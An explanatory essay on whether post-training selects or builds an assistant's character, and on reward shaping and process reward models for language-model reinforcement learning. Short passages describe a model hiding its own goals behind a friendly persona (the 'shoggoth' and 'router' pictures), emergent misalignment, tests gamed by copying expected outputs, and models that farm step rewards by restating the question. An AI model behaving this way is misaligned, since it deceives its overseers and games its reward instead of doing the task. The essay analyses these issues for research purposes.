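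Suppose a helpful character starts with a weight of 1%, and is ten times as likely as the rest to produce each training response. The odds start at 1 to 99, are about even after two examples, and reach about 100 to 1 after four. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this neatly. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version, in which post-training only reweights what the base model already predicts, and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

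Marks and colleagues add that the persona selection model allows post-training to teach new skills. No character in the web text knew the syntax Claude uses to operate external tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The Assistant also need not be one consistent person, because training leaves a distribution of personas that each conversation narrows further. Some assistants fall out of character when users ask them to repeat a single word many times, and their output eventually degenerates into something like raw training text. A model can also portray the Assistant poorly, which is how they explain assistants that miscount the letters in "strawberry".

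These allowances are reasonable, but they make the account hard to refute from behaviour alone. If a new skill counts as something the Assistant has learned, and a bizarre mistake counts as bad writing, few responses could contradict the account. Once the model has responded, it is also easy to find some character who would have behaved the same way. Evidence from inside the models is therefore more useful.

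### What base models already contain

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers look for directions in these numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, so most features keep their meaning.

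The Assistant also shares features with other characters. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and on stories about people who face one. Other features are active on text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers add these features to the activations during a conversation, the Assistant behaves the same way, so the features help cause the behaviour.

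Researchers have found that post-training does add some features, many of them related to refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or the format of a dialogue. In one study, these made up less than 1% of all features. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their account look stronger than it is, because features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones and so easier to find. The number of features is also a poor measure of their importance, since a few features for refusing could change an assistant a great deal.

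Emotions show a similar pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) detect emotion as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. Tuning rearranged representations that the base models already had.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how early such representations form, using 17 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 saved during pre-training. The researchers had each version write about a person called Alex, whom the prompt described as, for example, either harmful or harmless. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless texts from those for the harmful texts gives a persona vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes should push the text toward the trait. The team did this for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness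 and humour.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion of nearly six trillion tokens. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Vectors from early versions still steered the finished Instruct model. Olmo's training text included instructions only near the end of pre-training, so the early vectors can't have come from them. Humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

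Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". This goes somewhat beyond their results. The earliest vectors have a similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pre-training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The team found broadly the same pattern in Apertus 8B, but there the vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the post-trained model. More importantly, a character is more than a single trait, so someone who thinks post-training builds the assistant could accept that the base model already represents traits such as cruelty and courtesy, and hold that post-training uses them to build the assistant.

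In the same experiment, the steering effects weakened at different stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect for impoliteness, as one would expect from polite demonstrations. The effects for evil and sycophancy weakened only with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added little, since checking mathematical answers doesn't directly reward or penalize cruelty or flattery.

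Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three post-trained models to play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main dimension of difference ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, and the default Assistant was close to the evaluator end. When the team had the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, read the same responses, the main dimensions were nearly identical. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters, but not that it would play them, because it didn't write the responses.

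In another test, Lu and colleagues calculated the direction from the average role to the default Assistant and added it to the activations of two base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions shifted toward supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious callings. Post-training therefore seems to select an Assistant derived mainly from helpful human characters, then build on it by adding other associations, such as being an AI.

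The other characters also remain available after post-training. In long simulated conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, the post-trained models' activations drifted away from the Assistant's end of the axis. If post-training had replaced the base model's characters with a single new one, it would be harder to explain where the models drifted to.

### A thousand examples, or none

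Before researchers could look for characters inside models, they studied how little training an assistant needs. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training and that later training teaches it which of its possible formats to use with people.

To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples were answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Human judges rated the resulting model, LIMA, as good as or better than GPT-4 on 43% of 300 test prompts, and as good as or better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. In a separate test, training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples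 from the same source did not improve the quality of its answers, as scored by ChatGPT.

LIMA was first trained only on single exchanges, and it failed in 15 of 42 replies across ten live conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed in 1 of 46 replies, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test was small, but 30 dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing.

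LIMA was weaker at responding safely to harmful requests. Only 13 of its thousand training examples dealt with toxic or malevolent requests, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it was less robust than commercial products. The thousand examples also came to about 750,000 tokens, so the training set was less minimal than it sounds.

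Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined token by token what post-training had changed. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

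This shows that the base model can continue an assistant's answer, which is easier than beginning one. At every step, the test gives it the chat model's preceding tokens rather than its own. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% amounts to about 16 tokens that the base model would be unlikely to choose. Even one of these, such as "sorry", can determine whether the model refuses a request.

Lin and colleagues then used no training at all. Their method, URIAL, gives the base model a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polished assistant. It builds on an earlier prompt by Askell and colleagues that contained 14 conversations. On the team's own set of 1,000 instructions, the base models of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with URIAL matched or surpassed their official tuned versions.

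Those two models were favourable cases. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL with more base models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, URIAL was competitive but fell short of the official tuned version for every model except the two in the original comparison. On the second turn it did significantly worse, perhaps because its prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

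Later research also narrowed the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that gains in style and format level off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. On tasks such as mathematics, however, performance $P$ keeps rising with the number of examples $D$ as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, mainly because the model's reasoning improves. Style can also affect accuracy. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model that answers directly and sometimes wrongly. With the tuned model's stylistic preferences added, it begins with words such as "To find", works step by step, and gets more answers right.

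Part of the dispute came from undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model. Pre-training makes strong performance reachable, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. On this definition, a model can contain an ability that is still hard to elicit, which is consistent with both LIMA's success and the long training that harder skills need.

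### How complete is the account?

Even if post-training selects a character, it might also create something else. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. A popular image for this is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.

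A mechanism called a router falls between the two. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. Training might produce a simple mechanism that estimates when a user is getting bored and switches to a different character. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal, so studying the characters would not reveal the goal.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues rules out the simplest version of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to set a task by flipping a coin. Heads meant an easy probability question and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The text stopped at "it came up", still in the user's turn. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So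 post-training changed the model's predictions about a coin, which the Assistant doesn't control. This might reflect goals in the underlying model, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the model writes. The researchers don't think the result settles the matter.

A more serious doubt is that, with enough reinforcement learning, a language model might learn to pursue goals effectively in a way that no character from a text explains. Networks that start from random weights have done this in chess and Go, reaching a superhuman level without any human examples. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, accepts that more intensive post-training may make models less like personas, and notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025.

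Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what a network already has. A model that can simulate many goal-directed people can earn reward by adapting one of them, which is easier than developing a new kind of agency. They also say that their account did not seem to become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, but this is the impression of people who find it useful, and they don't offer a measurement. Their argument also depends on the task, because a human character is suited to answering questions in conversation but not to running hundreds of factories or reading raw genomic data.

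Reinforcement learning could also keep the Assistant but gradually distort it. Each update might slightly loosen its standard of honesty, for example, until it resembled nobody in the training text. Selection would then explain where the Assistant came from but would describe the final character poorly. The mixed English and Chinese in R1-Zero's reasoning may be a mild example of this, though only in style.

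### What each answer predicts about small steps

If post-training selects a character, the first few steps should have the greatest effect, and traits should change together. The effect of rewarding a step should also depend on the kind of character it suggests, as well as how close it comes to the goal. Suppose two programs each pass half of a set of tests. One is an honest but incomplete attempt, and the other contains expected outputs copied from the tests. A partial-progress reward that only counts passed tests scores them equally, but they suggest very different characters. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways, fits this view. So does the finding that explicitly requesting the fault during training can prevent the bad behavior from spreading.

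Selection can bring out a rare character through small steps, but unlike construction, it can't produce one that the base model is unable to write. Under Bayes' rule, a character with an initial weight of one in a million reaches even odds after six examples that each favour it ten to one, but a weight of zero stays at zero however many examples follow.

If post-training builds dispositions, progress should be slower and more local than if it selects them. Each step would strengthen the behaviour it rewards and others that depend on the same skill, and a long enough series could produce behaviour the base model never showed. The order of the steps would matter more, because each would build on the last. Skinner's continuous shift in the height of a pigeon's head is closer to building than the peck that appeared fully formed, which is closer to selection.

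The evidence so far suggests that post-training selects an assistant's manner but may build its skills. An assistant's tone and format appear after a hundred to a thousand examples and draw on representations that form early in pre-training, as selection predicts. Reasoning keeps improving with further examples, which looks more like construction, although whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable is a separate dispute. For dispositions such as honesty, a researcher could save versions of a model throughout a long run of reinforcement learning and test traits that the reward never touches. Selection predicts that these traits will shift together towards a recognisable character. If they stay the same while the rewarded behaviour changes, construction is the better description.

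## When does rewarding intermediate steps leave the goal unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the university slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that the reward function did reward circling. The learning algorithm had worked properly, but the extra reward had changed which behaviour was best.

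### Why a circle can pay

Suppose the bicycle earns one point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, each lap takes it about 100 metres closer and then 100 metres away again, earning 100 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. The circling bicycle matches that total after ten laps and passes it on the eleventh. The straight ride earns about three times as much per metre ridden, but the bicycle can keep circling indefinitely. A large prize at the goal would only increase the number of laps needed to earn more than the straight ride.

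The same reasoning applies to any loop, meaning any series of steps that ends in the state where it began. If the total reward around the loop is positive, every repetition adds more, and enough repetitions yield more than any fixed reward for finishing. This total includes both the rewards that define the task and those the engineer has added. One repair is to subtract as much reward for each metre the bicycle loses as it receives for each metre it gains. The added rewards then sum to zero around every loop.

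### Rewards from a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can express how close the state is to the goal. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward received $i$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the added reward is the change in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a policy is best with these added rewards if and only if it is best without them.

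The proof is short for an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and then stops. Its first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$. The next adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ after discounting, so the two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. Every other intermediate potential cancels in the same way, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If $U$ is the total reward without shaping, the total with shaping is

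$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The start $s_0$ is fixed before the learner acts, so $\Phi(s_0)$ affects every policy equally. If the potential is also zero wherever an attempt stops, the middle term disappears. Shaping then shifts the total reward of every attempt from the same start by the same amount, so it does not change how any policies rank against each other. A policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore also nearly optimal without it.

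The rule allows any potential that depends only on the state, even a misleading one. When rewards are not discounted, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state, after which there are no more rewards. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

The potential has to be zero where an episode ends, which is easy to get wrong. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the final step earns $1000\gamma$ for the first ending and $100+10\gamma$ for the second. The ending with no reward therefore earns more whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

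The potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the shaping reward on the last step cancels whatever the attempt has accumulated. Leaving out the shaping reward on that step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because the potential of the state just before the end still affects the total. The final potential also has to be zero when a time limit cuts an attempt short, whatever state the attempt has reached.

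### An example with five states

Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle on a line of four places, $s_1$ to $s_4$, with a goal beyond the last. The reward is −1 for each move between neighbouring places and 100 for the move from $s_4$ to the goal, with no discounting. To speed up learning, an engineer might add 3 points for every move to the right, or might instead use potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four places and 0 for the goal. These are Klassen's potentials lowered by 9, which leaves the differences unchanged and makes the potential at the goal zero.

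| | Task reward alone | Bonus for moving right | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One move right and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight ride from $s_1$ to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| The same ride with one detour right and back | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With the simple bonus, each detour adds a point, so the bicycle earns the most by delaying the goal as long as it can. With the potential, both rides earn 9 points more than they did originally, so the straight one keeps its lead of 2. A small enough bonus would also have been harmless. With a bonus of 1.5, for example, each detour loses half a point. Rewards that don't come from a potential can therefore also be safe, but the engineer has to check them against the particular task.

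### What shaping changes

Potential-based shaping leaves the order of policies unchanged, but it can still affect how quickly a learner finds a good one. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, for algorithms that keep a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow, for each action in each state. A learner that starts with Q-values set by the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without the potential in its Q-values but gets the shaping rewards. Shaping of this kind is therefore equivalent to a first guess about how promising each state is, and it speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good that guess is.

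The perfect guess would be the optimal value of each state, meaning the total reward that the best policy can expect from there. With that potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so a mistake shows up at once instead of at the end of the attempt. No one has these values in advance, but a rough estimate can be quite simple. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, the learner crossed a grid, collecting four numbered flags in order before going to a goal. If $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly from the start, one potential they tried was

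$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

If $t$ is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. The state has to record which flags the learner has collected. Otherwise, the potential would depend on the learner's history as well as the state.

### Whole attempts and single steps of text

A language model's state always includes its history, so any fixed rule that scores unfinished text can serve as a potential. The model can't return to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer, but it can still collect the same reward repeatedly. For example, if it earns a point for every correct statement, it can repeat one correct statement to earn more points. Repetition earns nothing if the reward is instead the increase in a score that counts different correct statements.

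The discount factor is usually 1 when language models are trained on outcome rewards, and a token limit ensures that every attempt ends. If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, successful or not, the telescoping sum gives an attempt at prompt $s_0$ with outcome reward $r$ a total reward of $r-\Phi(s_0)$. The shift is the same for every attempt at that prompt.

Potential-based shaping does not help an update that compares whole attempts, however good the potential is, because it adds the same constant to every reward in the group. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, and the version in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) also divides by the standard deviation. Adding a constant changes neither the differences from the average nor the standard deviation. For example, with a prompt potential of 0.1, seven failures and one success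 score −0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, but their advantages before any division are still −0.125 and +0.875. If all eight attempts fail, they all score −0.1 and every advantage is zero, as it would be without shaping.

The information is lost in the summing, because GRPO then credits every token equally, even filler, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Shaping rewards can help only if the algorithm uses them before adding them up. Suppose the potential estimates the chance of solving the problem from a given point, and an attempt fails in three steps:

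| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Change at this step | Total from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proves a useful result | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Writes a wrong answer | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The changes add up to −0.10, as they would for any failed attempt at this prompt. Individually, they credit the useful result and penalise the mistake. If the potential is exactly the current model's chance of success, each change equals that step's advantage, and on average the updates still optimise the outcome reward. If the potential is wrong, training will favour steps that raise the potential without raising the chance of success, and a model can learn to exploit such errors.

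An engineer can avoid this bias by crediting each step with the total reward from that step to the end, as in the last column. That total equals the outcome reward minus the potential before the step. Since that potential was fixed before the model chose the step, subtracting it doesn't favour any choice on average, so the expected update is the same as with the outcome reward alone. Subtracting it can also make training less noisy. Crediting each step only with its own change in potential can offer more guidance, but the result depends on how accurate the potential is.

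In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models that acted over several turns, for instance to search for evidence. After each attempt, a frozen copy of the same model rescored the attempt's tokens with written advice about the task in its prompt. Tokens that this copy scored as more likely than the average for that turn got positive rewards, and the others got negative ones. Because these rewards sum to zero within each turn, they would cancel out of the attempt's total, so the team stored them separately and used them to vary the size of the update from token to token.

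Any rewards that sum to zero over a turn can be written afterwards as differences of some potential. Zhang and colleagues note that this isn't enough for the theorem, which requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state. Their potential doesn't meet this condition, because the average they subtract includes tokens that the model had not yet written. They report consistent gains on three interactive benchmarks, so the method can work, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the goal.

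*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that even ordinary GRPO assigns credit to parts of attempts whenever several attempts in a group begin with the same tokens. If four of eight attempts succeed, for example, each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. For an opening shared by one success and two failures, these advantages add up to −0.5, while the rest of the successful attempt still gets +0.5. This works only if some attempts in the group succeed and others fail.

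### The price of crediting failed attempts

A potential equal to the model's own chance of success doesn't help much with problems the model never solves, because that chance is close to zero at every step. Partial credit for such problems has to come from another measure of progress, such as the number of intermediate results reached. For failed attempts to earn different total rewards, they also have to keep some of their credit at the end, which breaks the condition that the potential is zero wherever an attempt stops.

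Suppose a solution has four points to reach, the last being the answer, and each point earns 1. A model can follow one of two plans:

| | Points reached | Average partial credit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | all four half the time, otherwise none | 2 | 50% |
| Plan B | always three | 3 | 0% |

An outcome reward favours plan A, and partial credit favours plan B, which never solves the problem. If a model uses each plan half the time, the average score is 2.5. Relative to that average, a successful attempt with plan A has an advantage of +1.5 and a failed one −2.5, so plan A's average advantage is −0.5. Every attempt with plan B has an advantage of +0.5. Successful attempts still get the largest positive advantage, but plan A's failures outweigh them, so training moves the model toward plan B.

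Partial credit favours plan A only if the plan succeeds more than 75% of the time. Dividing the solution more finely raises this threshold. With 20 points, and a plan B that always reaches 19, plan A would need to succeed more than 95% of the time. A bonus for reaching the answer helps, but the bonus needed depends on how often the better plan succeeds. In the four-point example, it must exceed 2 if the success rate is 50%, and 296 if the rate is 1%. An engineer facing a hard problem doesn't know the success rate of a plan that the model has hardly tried, and so can't calculate the bonus needed.

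Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that partial credit can leave the best policies the same as under the outcome reward, even when failed attempts keep that credit. Their method gives an attempt credit for each point of a reference solution that it reaches. An attempt that reaches the answer by another route gets credit for all the points. Without that rule, a short correct solution could score less than a long failed one that followed the reference.

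The proof again uses a telescoping sum. An attempt's total reward is the number of points it has reached by the end, which is at most $n$, the number of points available. The average can equal $n$ only if the model reaches the answer with probability 1. Fu and colleagues assume that some policy does this, so the best policies under partial credit are exactly those that always succeed, which are also the best under the outcome reward.

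The choice between plans A and B doesn't meet this assumption, because neither always succeeds. If a plan C always succeeded, it would average 4 points and be the best under either reward. But plan B would still score higher than plan A, so a model that hadn't yet found plan C would still learn to prefer B to A. Fu and colleagues' result guarantees only that the best plan stays the best, whereas shaping with a potential of zero at the end preserves the order of all the plans.

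### How often does some policy always succeed?

For a single mathematics problem with a known solution, the assumption is easy to meet in principle. The same tokens always produce the same text, so a policy that writes the correct solution every time succeeds with probability 1, as long as the solution fits within the token limit. If plan A fails only because the model sometimes samples a bad token, training could remove the failures. The assumption is harder to meet if the failures come from outside the model, such as from a website that doesn't always respond. It is also doubtful for a collection of problems, since one network with a limited number of weights would have to solve all of them every time.

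The token limit also matters. Fu and colleagues suggest that training falls into one of three cases. If the limit is too short for any solution, the best a model can do is collect partial credit. At a medium length, the pressure to finish in time leads the model to guess early and stop reasoning. The best policy aims to complete the task, as the proof requires, only when there is ample room. Their artificial tasks generally had enough room, but their mathematics training fell into the other two cases. On the hardest set, the model's success rate before training was zero with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and 0.4% with about 8,000. These rates give little reason to rely on the proof's assumption for the hard problems where engineers most need partial credit, though they don't prove that no policy could succeed.

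Another way to restore the goal is to withdraw the earlier rewards, as Skinner did. An engineer can begin with partial credit and later switch to the outcome reward, which makes plan A the better choice again. But the model still has to try plan A to learn this. If it follows plan A in 10% of its attempts at the time of the switch, about 34% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If partial credit has already reduced plan A to 0.1% of attempts, only about 0.4% of groups do.

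## How is progress through a piece of reasoning measured?

There is no obvious way to measure how close half a page of algebra is to the answer, so partial credit for reasoning needs a scorer, usually a process reward model. Which steps get credit depends on the labels used to train the scorer. People can write those labels, or a program can work them out from how often attempts succeed. For some tasks, engineers can skip labelling steps and instead count how many parts of the job an attempt completed.

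### Labels from people

A language model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what training on final answers alone can produce. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the daily number and got the right total.

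A DeepMind team used a model with 70 billion weights and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and all the others as incorrect. The team used the resulting 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to train a process reward model. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts from the steps so far whether the final answer will be right. Its labels came from checking answers automatically.

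The team trained the model with expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model generated 96 candidates, the team fine-tuned it on the best ones, and the cycle repeated. When the team used the process model to pick the best, they selected at every step instead of once per solution. At test time, they also used a reward model to choose among 96 answers.

| Starting point | Standard for keeping attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
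|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | correct final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | outcome model's score | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | correct final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | outcome model's score | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | process model's score | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The process model, trained on human step labels, did not beat the outcome model, partly because the outcome model had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer, but warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Another reason is that the process model had far less training data. The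 last column is noisy. The 3.8% could be anything from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to find an error.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected many more labels. Annotators for OpenAI marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The team mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current process model scored highly. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Supervision stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution the process model's training data differed from an outcome model's only in showing where that mistake was.

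The team then sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution that the process model scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the process model's choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's choice and 61.3% for a majority vote among the answers. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also produced better results in a smaller experiment where the data were identical.

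These results concern choosing among samples. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. The difference matters because choosing among samples leaves the model unchanged, while reinforcement learning shifts it toward anything that scores well, including incorrect steps that the scorer rates highly.

Human labels also measure correctness more than progress. Annotators gave a step a positive label if it was correct and reasonable, and a sentence that restates the question is usually both. They could label a valid but poor suggestion neutral, but this only partly separates steps that make progress from steps that are just correct.

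### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model that finishes each partial solution several times. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. If the model writes $N$ endings after step $s_i$, with answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step gets either a soft or a hard label:

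$$y^{\text{soft}}_{s_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*] \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}}_{s_i}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A step's soft label is the share of its endings that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. Using eight endings per step and hard labels, the team built a training set of about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A ten-step solution needs about 80 extra endings, which takes a lot of computing but costs much less than paying people to label the steps.

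To check the labels, the researchers annotated 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four endings matched the annotations 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more endings. Suppose the model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time. That step then gets a positive label 19% of the time with four endings, 34% with eight, and 96% with 64. Soft labels don't have this problem, although the choice of label made no substantial difference to the finished scorer.

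On hard problems, the labels err in the opposite direction, marking correct steps as wrong. If the model succeeds only 0.5% of the time after a correct step, sampling eight endings gives that step a positive label only 3.9% of the time. So completion rates are least informative on the problems where an outcome reward also gives no signal, unless the endings come from a model that is better at those problems than the one being trained.

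Wang and colleagues used their scorer for reinforcement learning. With PPO and a reward after every step, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a learned outcome model as the reward, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards added about two points on each benchmark.

The scorer was less useful for choosing solutions after the model had been trained with it. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 solutions by its scores gave 37.3% accuracy on a subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the scorer gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Human labels also become less useful when the model being scored changes. On open models, a scorer trained on the automatic labels beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of their dataset and partly to OpenAI's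 annotators having labelled GPT-4's solutions.

### The change in another model's chances

A success rate mixes the value of a step with the value of everything before it. A step that lowers a promising solution's chances by 5 points can still outrank one that raises a poor solution's chances by 20. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure the change:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-V^{\mu}(s_h)$$

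Here $s_h$ is the problem with the steps written so far, and $a_h$ is the next step. The policy $\mu$, called the prover, is a different model from the one being trained. $V^\mu$ is the prover's chance of solving the problem if it continues from $s_h$, and $Q^\mu$ is its chance if it continues after $a_h$ has been added.

As an example, take the problem of adding up the multiples of 3 below 100, with invented success rates for a prover that starts at 40%:

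| Step | Correct? | Prover's chance afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the sum of all multiples of 3 below 100." | yes | 40% | 0 |
| "These are 3 times the numbers from 1 to 33." | yes | 70% | +0.30 |
| "The numbers from 1 to 33 add up to 551." | no, 561 | 5% | −0.65 |
| "So the answer is 1,653." | no, 1,683 | 0% | −0.05 |

The opening step is correct but makes no progress. A human annotator would probably mark it positive. With eight endings, its hard label would be 1 about 98% of the time, and its soft label would be around 0.4. A model that earned 0.4 for every such sentence could keep restating the question, just as the bicycle kept circling. Setlur and colleagues found that when they rewarded steps by a strong prover's success rate, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

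Measuring the change removes that incentive, but the result depends on the prover. The model in training can't usefully be its own prover, because the update would be the same as with outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover would recover from the wrong sum in the third step and still succeed, while a very weak one would fail from every point. In both cases, the measured progress would be close to zero for every step. A useful prover succeeds after some of the model's steps and fails after others, and doesn't rank the steps too differently from the model.

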